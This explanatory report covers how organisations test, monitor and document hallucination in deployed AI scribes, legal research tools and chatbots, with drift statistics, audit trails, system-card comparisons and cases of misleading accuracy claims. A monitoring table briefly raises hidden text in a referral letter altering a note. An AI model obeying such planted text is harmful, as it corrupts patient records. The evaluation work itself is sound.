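Transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both office notes and discharge summaries. Doctors then removed 59% of the remaining errors in the office notes but only 16% in the discharge summaries. The doctors had the harder task, because the transcriptionists had already corrected the easy mistakes. Raw speech recognition also produces many obvious errors, whereas an AI scribe's errors read smoothly, so a second reader of AI notes probably won't remove 95% of them. Still, the discharge summaries show that requiring a doctor to sign a document can lead to very few additional corrections.

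If two readers each catch a third of the errors, and what one catches has no bearing on what the other catches, together they catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. In practice they will tend to miss the same subtle errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is also checking.

None of these measures helps much with omissions unless the reviewer can see which facts are missing. In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) present a prototype that shows reviewers the facts missing from summaries of sworn witness testimony, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of pages. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers, and the program lists those that the summary leaves out or only partly covers. The paper demonstrates the prototype but does not measure whether lawyers catch more errors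 with it. The list can also be incomplete, since the model may miss facts in the transcript.

### The Deloitte and KPMG reports

Large consulting firms have published reports with invented sources despite having review procedures. In December 2024 Australia's employment department commissioned Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report came out on 4 July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

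Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found more than a dozen fabricated items attributed to his own colleagues in Deloitte's report. He could recognise them without a systematic check because he knew his colleagues' work. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of Azure OpenAI, and it refunded part of its A$440,000 fee. According to Fortune (2025), it maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

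In June 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, used software to uncover errors in an October 2025 KPMG report on how businesses use AI. Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI*. The report also made false claims about AI use at the bank UBS, Britain's NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, the Financial Times verified the errors and all four organisations disputed the claims. KPMG withdrew the report, which had been public for about eight months.

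A faulty citation does not always mean that the claim it supports is false. In KPMG's report on AI, 40 of the 45 citations were faulty, but about half of the factual claims attached to the 45 citations appeared to be false or misattributed, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. Reviewers can catch some errors without an outside source by comparing figures within a report. EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 that valued the whole market for loyalty points at just over US$200 billion and said at most half of the points were unused, but later valued the unused points alone at more than US$200 billion, according to AB magazine, published by the accounting body ACCA.

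These cases show that faulty reports can get through review at large firms, but not how often. Nobody has counted the AI-assisted reports these firms publish, and mistakes that internal reviewers fix stay private. GPTZero was looking for hallucinations and had a product to promote, so the reports it publicised are not a random sample. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether reviewers read the citations and missed the problems or never checked them. If reviewers skipped the citations, they need a required step, such as looking up every reference, more than better training.

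### Disagreement among experts

Professionals who miss errors in drafts also supply the labels used to test models and detectors. In the *OmitEHR* study, two board-certified clinicians each judged ten possible omissions per summary. On average, both confirmed 2.84 of the ten and at least one confirmed 5.64, so the number of omissions found about doubles if one clinician's confirmation is enough.

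Raw agreement overstates how consistently the two clinicians judged the candidates. They gave the same verdict on 72% of the program's candidates and 74% of a rival program's. In the rival's case, they agreed mostly because both rejected the candidates. If each clinician confirmed about the same number, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.4 for the first set and 0.2 for the second.

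Annotators can also mark errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), domain experts rechecked passages that annotators had marked as errors in short summaries and found nothing wrong with slightly over half of them. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long source marked it as an error. By contrast, two raters agreed on 39 of 40 judgements in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, where they checked whether scripted interpreting mistakes had reached the AI scribe's note. They knew what to look for, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well experts agree when they have to find the errors themselves.

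A tester should have at least two experts label the same outputs independently, and publish their raw agreement and kappa separately for hallucinations and omissions. The overlap between the experts' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one expert finds 12 genuine errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second expert found two-thirds of the first one's errors. If the second expert also found two-thirds of all the errors, the total is 15, and the two experts together have found 14. The true total is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one expert to find tend to be hard for the other.

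A tester can measure what experts miss more directly by planting known errors among the outputs. The tester can then correct the hallucination rate the experts report, in the same way as a model grader's, if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

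## What makes error testing continuous

Suppose a clinic records 300 visits in January, has its doctors write down the correct facts for each, and uses the recordings to test its AI scribe. A technician runs the test every Monday and finds a hallucination in about 2% of the notes. In April the clinic starts seeing patients who need an interpreter. By June they account for a tenth of visits, and 12% of their notes contain a hallucination because the scribe confuses the interpreter's words with the patient's. Across all visits, the rate has risen to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The Monday test still gives 2% because none of the 300 recordings includes an interpreter.

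The clinic could run this test every hour and still not detect the problem. Frequency matters less than whether the results would change when the error rate does. Four kinds of change can raise it:

| What changes | Example | Would a fixed test show it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A vendor switches to a new language model | Yes, at the next run |
| The sources | A clinic's new records system stops showing when a drug was discontinued | Only if the test uses the live records |
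| The users | A clinic starts seeing patients with interpreters | No |
| The facts | A court overturns a legal rule | No, and the answer key is now wrong |

Testing is continuous if it would reveal each of these changes soon enough for someone to act. A fixed test can mislead when facts change. For example, a test written before a court overturned a rule would pass a legal research tool that still states the old rule and fail one that states the new rule.

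### The same questions every day

Fixed questions are still useful for showing how steady a system's answers are. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has built a benchmark around this idea. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on questions that matter to democracy. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the charity put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. A Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

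The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some answers were out of date because the chatbot had missed a change in a policy or figure. Several chatbots described rules specific to one UK nation as if they applied across the UK. How openly the chatbots attributed claims to sources also varied. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

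Daily testing makes occasional failures visible. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in twenty, a single test has a 5% chance of catching the error. Over ten weeks, weekly tests have a 40% chance of catching it, and daily tests have a 97% chance. A buyer who tries a tool only once before signing a contract may therefore miss the problem.

Repeating the same questions is much less useful for measuring overall accuracy than for detecting change. Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation were 0.5, the 1,540 answers would be about as informative as 43 answers to different questions. Full Fact's benchmark can detect changes in a model or its sources. It can also detect changes in the facts if the fact-checkers keep their own answers up to date, but it cannot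 detect changes in what the public asks about.

Fixed questions also leave out current news. Full Fact has reported that Grok misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that avoids this limit by testing six commercial chatbots on current stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, though most of the stories were not, and the chatbots did worse in Hindi. A tool's error rate could therefore rise just because it gains users who speak another language. However, fresh questions may be harder one month than the next, which makes it difficult to tell whether a chatbot has improved.

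### A working programme

No single test covers all four kinds of change, so the clinic needs several that make up for one another's gaps.

The 300 recordings can also serve as a regression set, a fixed set of cases that testers run before and after each change to see what it broke. Because both versions process the same recordings, even a small set can be informative. Suppose the old version makes errors in 6 notes and the new version in 13. Those totals alone could easily differ by chance. But if the new version spoiled 8 sound notes and fixed only 1 faulty one, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Since notes vary between runs, testers should run each version several times. They should also run the set on a schedule, in case the vendor changes the model without telling anyone.

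To learn the current error rate, the clinic needs experts to check a random sample of live notes against the recordings. These checks could reveal the interpreter problem even if nobody had foreseen it. But a random sample can easily miss rare errors. If an error occurs in one note in a thousand, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example. Rao and colleagues also cite research which found that labels for a system in use, such as these experts' judgements, are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

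Experts can check extra notes from visits where an error seems likely or would do serious harm, such as visits with an interpreter or a new prescription. This catches more errors per hour of expert time, but only the kinds that someone thought to look for.

An automatic detector can check every note, including the many that no expert will read. But if experts review only the notes it flags, the clinic will never learn which errors the detector missed, so experts also need to label some of the notes it didn't flag.

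User reports take little effort to collect and can come from any visit, but they miss errors that users cannot recognise. For example, a doctor who has forgotten that a specialist stopped the patient's metformin has no reason to report a note that still lists it. Many users also won't report errors they do notice. One participant in a workshop held by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. A change in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. If a clinic receives ten in June after five in May, the scribe may have got worse, or the clinic may have been busier or moved the report button to a more visible place.

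Repeated testing is useful only if somebody has decided in advance what result will trigger action. A sensible rule might be that one dangerous error, such as a wrong dose, prompts an immediate review, while a rise in minor errors prompts one only if it passes a statistical threshold. The clinic should measure that rise against the January rate. If it compares each month only with the month before, a rate that climbs by 0.2 points a month could double in ten months without triggering a review.

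Agreeing on the criterion beforehand also prevents arguments over what the data show. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged it unfair to Black defendants because of its false positive rates, and the developer defended it using a different definition of fairness. A clinic and its vendor could similarly disagree about whether outdated medication counts as a hallucination. The paper also notes that deployed systems must be fixed quickly, which rules out retraining the whole model. The clinic's realistic choices are to return to an earlier version, switch off a feature, or have doctors write the notes for interpreted visits themselves.

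Finally, errors that experts confirm should go into the regression set, so that testers can see if a later version brings them back. As the set grows, it fills with old failures, and its error rate no longer resembles the clinic's. The vendor may also tune the scribe to pass those cases. To guard against both problems, the clinic can keep its original 300 recordings as a separate group and withhold some newer cases from the vendor. Someone also has to review the answer keys when facts change.

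### How many outputs it takes to detect drift

The most expensive part of the programme is the expert labelling. The number of labelled outputs needed in each of two periods to tell a hallucination rate p₁ from a rate p₂ is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For the clinic's rise from 2% to 3%, n is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001, or roughly 3,800. Larger changes take far fewer labels:

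| Rise in hallucination rate | Labelled outputs needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |

Checking 3,800 notes against their recordings takes over 300 hours at five minutes per note. A single clinic is more likely to label 200 notes per period, which gives it only about a one in ten chance of detecting the rise from 2% to 3%. Small samples are still worthwhile because they will reveal a scribe that has become dramatically worse, but a month with no detected rise is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

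A sequential test can save labels by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is clear. In a version that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester keeps a running score. To decide whether 2% or 3% of notes are faulty, the tester adds about 40 points for each faulty note and subtracts 1 for each sound one. The score tends to fall at 2%, where there are 49 sound notes for every faulty one, and to rise at 3%, where there are only about 32. The tester concludes that the rate has risen if the score reaches about +270, and that it has not if the score reaches about −150.

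Wald's sequential test takes about 860 labels on average if the rate is 3% and 690 if it is still 2%. A comparable test of fixed size, which also looks only for an increase and treats the January rate as known, needs about 1,400, so the sequential test saves between a third and a half of the labels. Most of the remaining difference from 3,800 comes from treating the January rate as known, which is reasonable only if the clinic measured it on a large sample.

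Repeating an ordinary test every week gives a tester the same flexibility but raises too many false alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Repeatedly restarting Wald's test causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Statisticians have designed detectors for monitoring without an end date that limit the chance of any false alarm over the life of the system.

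Stratified sampling divides outputs into groups and samples each one separately. It reduces the required sample most when a change affects one identifiable group. The clinic's whole rise from 2% to 3% comes from interpreted visits, where the rate is 12%. To tell 12% from 2%, the formula gives a required sample of only about 100 interpreted notes and 100 others, compared with 3,800 per period for a plain random sample. However, the clinic has to suspect interpreted visits beforehand. If it instead tests twenty groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm.

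The results from such a sample need reweighting to estimate the error rate for the whole clinic. If experts find 12 faulty notes among the 100 interpreted visits and 2 among the 100 others, the raw rate is 7%. Interpreted visits make up only a tenth of all the clinic's visits, so the reweighted rate is 3%.

Model graders can also reduce the cost. They are usually poor at estimating a low hallucination rate, but detecting a change in it is somewhat easier, because the tester doesn't need to know the grader's sensitivity and specificity precisely as long as they stay constant. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a rise in the true rate from 2% to 3% moves the share of flagged notes from 11.4% to 12.1%. Detecting that rise takes about 33,000 graded notes per period, which is too many for a clinic but feasible for a vendor with hundreds of clinics. A grader with 85% sensitivity and 99.7%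 specificity, the level Claude Opus 4.7 reached on reviews of scientific papers, would need about 5,200 notes.

The grader can drift too. If its specificity fell from 90% to 89%, the flagged share would rise to 12.4% with no change in the scribe, which is a larger change than the one the clinic is looking for. The vendor should therefore keep the same version of the grader for as long as possible. It also needs experts to label a new calibration sample in each period, so that it can correct for the grader's current sensitivity and specificity. Paying for those labels uses up part of the money the grader saved.

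### Checking the changes that automated tests approve

Developers make many small changes to a deployed system, such as rewording its instructions or adjusting its search step, and they increasingly use automated test scores to help decide which changes to release. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a developer can safely rely on the score alone. The test must agree with human judges about individual outputs, and an improvement in its score must also predict an improvement for users. To establish the second condition, the developer needs a record of how each past change affected the score and how it performed in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users the old or new version and compares the outcomes.

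Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the example of an invented customer support assistant. A model grader scores whether its replies correctly resolve the customer's problem. The real outcome is whether customers manage without a human agent and don't come back within seven days. Under Schultzberg's assumptions, the developer can release a change without an A/B test if the score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, and drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02, with at most a 10% chance of a wrong decision in either case. About 14% of changes score well enough to release and 6% score badly enough to drop, so the other 80% still need an A/B test.

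Once this rule is in force, the developer sees real outcomes only for changes with middling scores. If high-scoring changes stop helping customers, perhaps because developers have learned what earns a high score, nobody collects the data that would show it. Schultzberg proves that the results for middling changes are compatible with any failure rate among the changes released on their scores alone. The solution is to A/B test a random share of those releases anyway.

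In a simulation, developers proposed 150 changes each round and released about 19 of them on the score alone. From the seventh round on, large gains in the score no longer brought matching gains for customers, and 31% of these releases failed to help, compared with the promised maximum of 10%. A monitor that used only the ordinary A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When developers also tested a random 40% of the releases, a sequential detector caught it in 96% of runs, a median of 3.5 rounds after it began. Harmful releases during the faulty period fell from 59 to 23 per run.

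The simulation suits a large online product better than a professional tool. With 40% of the 19 releases in each round checked, the detector needed results from roughly 27 checked releases. A vendor that made ten releases a year and checked the same share would need almost seven years to collect that many, or nearly three if it checked every release. Small vendors would do better to treat each release as unproven and have experts compare live notes from the old and new versions. Schultzberg's rule leads to a similar policy when the evidence is weak. In 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, a grader's ratings of headline clarity had almost no relation to clicks, and the rule would have released nothing without an A/B test. That is unsurprising, since clarity and clicks are different goals, but a scribe vendor that tests for complete, readable notes could be wrong to assume that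 those notes are also accurate.

Uneven grading, which Fiedler found between models, can also distort a comparison of two versions of the same system. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a grader accepts 90% of good replies and rejects 95% of bad ones. A new version of the assistant gives good replies 2 percentage points more often, but in a style that makes the grader 3 points less likely to accept them. The score falls by 0.25 points even though the assistant has improved. Grading more replies narrows the margin of error but doesn't remove this bias, so each version needs its own human labels.

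### The state of practice

The broadest account of how organisations monitor AI systems after release is the March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew 33, 26 and 157 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. (These add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) They divide monitoring into six categories, and the right-hand column below shows how each might apply to an AI scribe:

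| Category | What it covers | A question for a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do notes still match the recordings? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Do drafts arrive before the next patient? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality of its output | Do doctors still read drafts before signing? |
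| Security | Attacks and misuse | Could text hidden in a referral letter alter a note? |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Does the vendor delete recordings on time? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do errors fall mostly on patients with interpreters? |

Hallucination falls mainly under functionality, though the harm it does also depends on human factors. These made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them.

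Most of the gaps they list concern steps that a working programme needs. There are no trusted standards for monitoring methods. Good ground truth is scarce, and participants were unsure how to set a baseline or how much a result should change before someone acts. They also found it hard to tell when a model had become stale. There was no agreement on how often to test, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The market for monitoring tools is growing quickly, but another participant asked whether anyone had assessed them.

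Some of the obstacles are organisational. A vendor knows when it has changed the model, and a clinic knows when its patients have changed, so each needs the other's information to interpret a rise in errors properly. Rao and colleagues report that privacy commitments and the personal data in activity logs can prevent companies from sharing this information. This is a particular problem for AI scribes, because experts need the recordings to check the notes. Their participants also complained about the cost of monitoring and the shortage of qualified staff. Even when monitoring finds a problem, it may be unclear who is responsible for fixing it.

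The report describes expert opinion from spring 2025 and reviews literature up to June 2025, so some of the gaps may have narrowed since. It does not measure whether monitoring reduces errors. The best evidence would be error rates from hospitals and firms before and after they began monitoring a tool. Organisations have little reason to publish these rates, since workshop participants described much of the relevant information as proprietary and saw few incentives to report incidents.

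## What documentation must record to be useful

When a clinic finds a draft note that lists a drug the patient no longer takes, several people need to know more. Another clinic that is thinking of buying the same AI scribe wants to know how often it makes such errors. The doctors who already use it want to know when to expect them. Whoever has to fix the fault needs to know which version of the model wrote the note, and from which documents. These questions call for separate records:

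| Record | Who keeps it | Who uses it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | The developer | Buyers and researchers | Tests before release and known limits |
| Local test record | The clinic or firm that uses the tool | Its own staff, and the vendor | Results on its own cases and known failures |
| Audit trail | Developer, vendor and clinic, each for its own part | Anyone investigating an error | The version, prompt and sources behind each output |

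In 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers publish a standard card of a page or two with each model. The card would state the intended use, describe the test data and break the results down by group, because a good average can hide a group for whom the model fails. System cards extended the idea to the whole product, including the filters and instructions around the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023, and a recent one from Anthropic runs to over 200 pages. But a card of any length describes a model at one moment. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call such documents snapshots and say that staff often compile them by hand from internal notes.

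The clinic has to write its own record, because the developer doesn't know that a tenth of the clinic's patients need an interpreter. For each known failure, the clinic should note an example, the conditions that cause it and what doctors should do about it. An entry might read "Attributes the interpreter's words to the patient. First seen June 2026. Write these notes yourself until the vendor's fix passes our tests." Blanchard and colleagues found that people check a system's output better when they know where it tends to fail, so the record may also prevent some errors.

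### What an entry about hallucination needs

A hallucination rate is useful to a stranger only if the stranger can tell what it measures and how far to trust it. The invented entry below, for the clinic's scribe, contains what such a reader needs:

| Item | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A statement in the draft that neither the recording nor the up-to-date medication list supports; excludes omissions | Settles whether an outdated drug counts |
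| Unit | Notes with at least one hallucination | A rate per statement would be far lower |
| Task | Notes of adult primary care visits, a tenth of them through an interpreter | Other patients may bring other errors |
| Items | 400 notes, drawn at random from all the clinic's notes in June 2026 | Hard or easy cases would shift the rate |
| Settings | Standard template, medication list switched on, drafts before any editing | The same model can do better or worse in another set-up |
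| Grader | Two doctors compared each note with its recording; they found 17 of 20 planted errors | Shows how many errors the check misses |
| Result | 12 of 400 notes, or 3.0% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%); 5 of the 40 interpreted visits | Shows how much could be chance |
| Date and version | 1 to 30 June 2026, scribe version 4.2 | The next version may behave differently |

Another clinic could use this entry to estimate its own error rate. Suppose 30% of its visits involve an interpreter. The scribe made errors in 5 of 40 interpreted notes (12.5%) and 7 of 360 others (1.9%), so the second clinic should expect errors in about 0.3 × 12.5% + 0.7 × 1.9%, or 5% of its notes. This is a rough estimate because it relies on only 40 interpreted visits, a number the reader can see in the entry. The reader can also adjust for errors the doctors missed. If real errors are as easy to spot as the planted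 ones, the first clinic's true rate is nearer 3.5% than 3%.

Now take the kind of entry that appears in a brochure:

> Clinically validated. Hallucination rate below 1%.

The brochure's "below 1%" could be true of the same scribe in the same month. If each note has 20 statements, the 400 notes contain 8,000. If each of the 12 faulty notes has two bad statements, the error rate per statement is 24 in 8,000, or 0.3%. A doctor would care that 3% of notes had errors, but nobody outside the company could work that out from "below 1%", and nobody could show that the brochure was wrong.

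### Advertised rates that nobody could check

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff in at least four large Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its rate accurately. It paid no penalty but agreed that whenever it advertises such a figure, it will explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it.

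The settlement left the true rate unknown, but readers should still question the testing behind a figure that low. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 outputs with no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Checking them by hand at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. A company could use an automatic grader instead, but readers would then need to know how many severe errors the grader misses. They also need to know what "severe" covers, because a narrow enough definition can bring almost any rate close to zero.

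A later US case concerned an accuracy claim that left out the task it applied to. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Workado, which advertised its program for detecting AI writing as 98% accurate. The commission cited tests in which the program was 53% accurate on general text, and alleged that it suited only academic writing. The case did not involve hallucination, but a buyer of an AI scribe tested only on quiet consultations would face the same problem.

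Sellers of legal research tools have made strong promises and later withdrawn them. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares old and new versions of their web pages. In 2024 LexisNexis published a post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". Further down, the post limited the promise to the linked citations, so a lawyer could still get an answer that misstated a real, correctly linked case. LexisNexis later replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title and removed the opening paragraph. By then a party in a US case had quoted that paragraph to explain why it had relied on the tool. The party's lawyer was fined $3,500.

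LLRX could reconstruct the change mainly because an internet archive had kept the old page. The same review found little evidence that Harvey, another legal AI company, had ever promised hallucination-free output. In 2024, Harvey published a hallucination rate and a benchmark, which at least gave customers something to examine.

### The figures for GPT-6 Astra

The largest developers also publish figures that a reader cannot interpret. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a launch post and a system card. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has a table row called "Internal hallucination benchmark" that lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no definition or footnote.

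The row may not measure factual accuracy about the world. It sits among the alignment results, and elsewhere in the post OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination" test, on which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own abilities. The row could well come from that test, since 12.2 is 2.9 times 4.2. If so, it measures errors such as a model claiming it can send an email when it can't, and is no help to a lawyer worried about invented cases. The Next Web (2026) reported simply that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%.

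The system card's hallucination results come instead from the user-flagged conversations, which OpenAI warns are not typical of ordinary use. The card does not state the number of conversations, who graded them or the margin of error. It does include 95% intervals for tests of whether users can trick the model into giving dangerous help, so OpenAI can evidently report margins of error when it chooses.

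The figures in the launch post also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. On the afternoon of 3 September, copies from 2:23 to 3:11 had 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. At 5:20 the figures were 2% and 9.4%, which increased Astra's advantage over Sol from about threefold to nearly fivefold. By the following evening, the page had returned to the earlier figures.

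OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. This is a reasonable account of why scores move, but it doesn't explain why this particular figure halved and then returned to its earlier level. A variation of a few percentage points is also about as large as the 4.2% itself, which is a reason to print a margin of error. The changes did not all favour OpenAI, since some rival models' scores on a health benchmark went up.

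Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, said the system card had hardly any detail about the internal hallucination benchmark and didn't even include the number of test items. That number would have told readers what to make of the change:

- With 200 items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 8%, so a second run could easily give something close to 2%.
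- With 5,000 items, the interval is about 3.6% to 4.8%. A result of 2% would then mean that OpenAI had changed the model, the settings or the grading.

OpenAI handled another revision much better. It had briefly raised Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%. In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI now explains that the 5.5% reflects a limit of 300 turns and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, so readers can decide which figure to use. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on benchmarks, told Forlini that late changes are normal, but that companies should report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

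A change log can record some of this information. On 22 September OpenAI noted in the system card that it had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because of a misconfiguration. The note doesn't include the old values or explain what the mistake was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, has a more useful log. For example, one entry corrects the setting at which the model did best on a business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort".

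### How other developers compare

Anthropic released a later card two days before OpenAI's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with the same underlying model. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. Its main factual test uses the public part of AA-Omniscience, with no web search:

| Item | Astra launch post | Astra system card | Mythos 5.1 system card |
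|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None | Factual error | Incorrect answer |
| Unit | None | Response | Question |
| Task | None | Conversations that users flagged | Factual questions on 41 topics |
| Number of items | None | None | None in the text, but the questions are public |
| Settings | Best score at any effort level | Several reasoning levels | No search |
| Grader's accuracy | None | None | None |
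| Margin of error | None | None in the text | Error bars |
| Version | Astra | Astra | Final version of Mythos 5.1 |

The biggest advantage of Anthropic's entry is that outsiders can obtain the questions and repeat the test. The headline result, a net score of 0.57, is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Readers can't work out the hallucination rate from that score alone, because 60% right and 3% wrong gives the same result as 78% right and 21% wrong. Anthropic therefore adds a chart of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. It also explains that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

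Another of Anthropic's measures is more relevant to someone choosing an AI scribe. Anthropic defines "input hallucination" as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages, and it scores important omissions separately. Each model's results are averages over about 4,100 automated investigations, with 95% intervals. Because the scores combine the frequency and severity of failures, a clinic can use them to rank models but not to estimate how many of its notes will be wrong.

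Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, but most customers get Fable 5.1, whose safeguards sometimes hand a request to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected outside tests of the earlier Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on another model in about 8% of tasks, and published a blended score. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of scores, one including the fallback answers. An entry that names only "Fable 5" doesn't make clear which system produced the answers.

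Google spreads its documentation over more pages. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists the areas tested but refers readers to a separate page for the methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers them to an earlier model's card for its known limitations. The index page, *Model cards*, helpfully gives the date each card last changed. Even so, a hospital that files a copy of one card may not have the information it needs, and a limitation written for one model may not apply to the next.

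Broader surveys have found large gaps in documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that limitations and evaluation were among the sections developers least often filled in. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a team based at Stanford, scores the largest developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may reflect revised indicators and a different group of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, so a company can evidently disclose far more than most do and stay in business. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean the disclosed figures are right. It also leaves out most of the firms that sell scribes and legal tools.

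### Tracing one output

Even a perfect system card could not explain why a particular note lists a drug that the patient has stopped taking. For that the clinic needs an audit trail, which Ojewale and colleagues define as a chronological, tamper-evident record of both technical events and human decisions. For the faulty note, an invented trail might contain:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 May | The vendor puts version 4.2 of the scribe into service |
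| 29 May | The practice manager approves connecting it to the clinic's new records system |
| 9 June, 10:14 | Version 4.2 drafts note 8812, using template 17, the recording and a medication list from the new system |
| 9 June, 10:31 | The doctor signs note 8812 without edits |
| 20 June | A pharmacist reports that note 8812 lists a discontinued drug |

Most organisations already hold much of this information, but it is scattered across places such as email threads, settings files and the vendor's papers. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined hospital group whose note-writing assistant may have contributed to delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. Investigators would need to know which version and prompt templates were active at each visit, how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged, and who approved extending the assistant from a small pilot to wider use. Ordinary technical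 logs tend to leave out such approvals, so the proposed trail also records them as events.

A trail is poor evidence if someone can quietly rewrite it after a patient complains. To prevent this, each entry carries a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the entry's contents and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n + fingerprint of entry n − 1)

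SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if even one letter of the input does. If someone alters the entry for 29 May, its fingerprint no longer matches, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will see where the mismatch begins. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that does this. They say the check also reveals whether anyone has cut the trail short, but a plain chain can't guarantee that, because the remaining entries still match if someone deletes the last few. Someone who controls the whole file could also change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. As a remedy, their design allows fingerprints to be stored with an outside timestamping service, where the clinic and vendor cannot change them.

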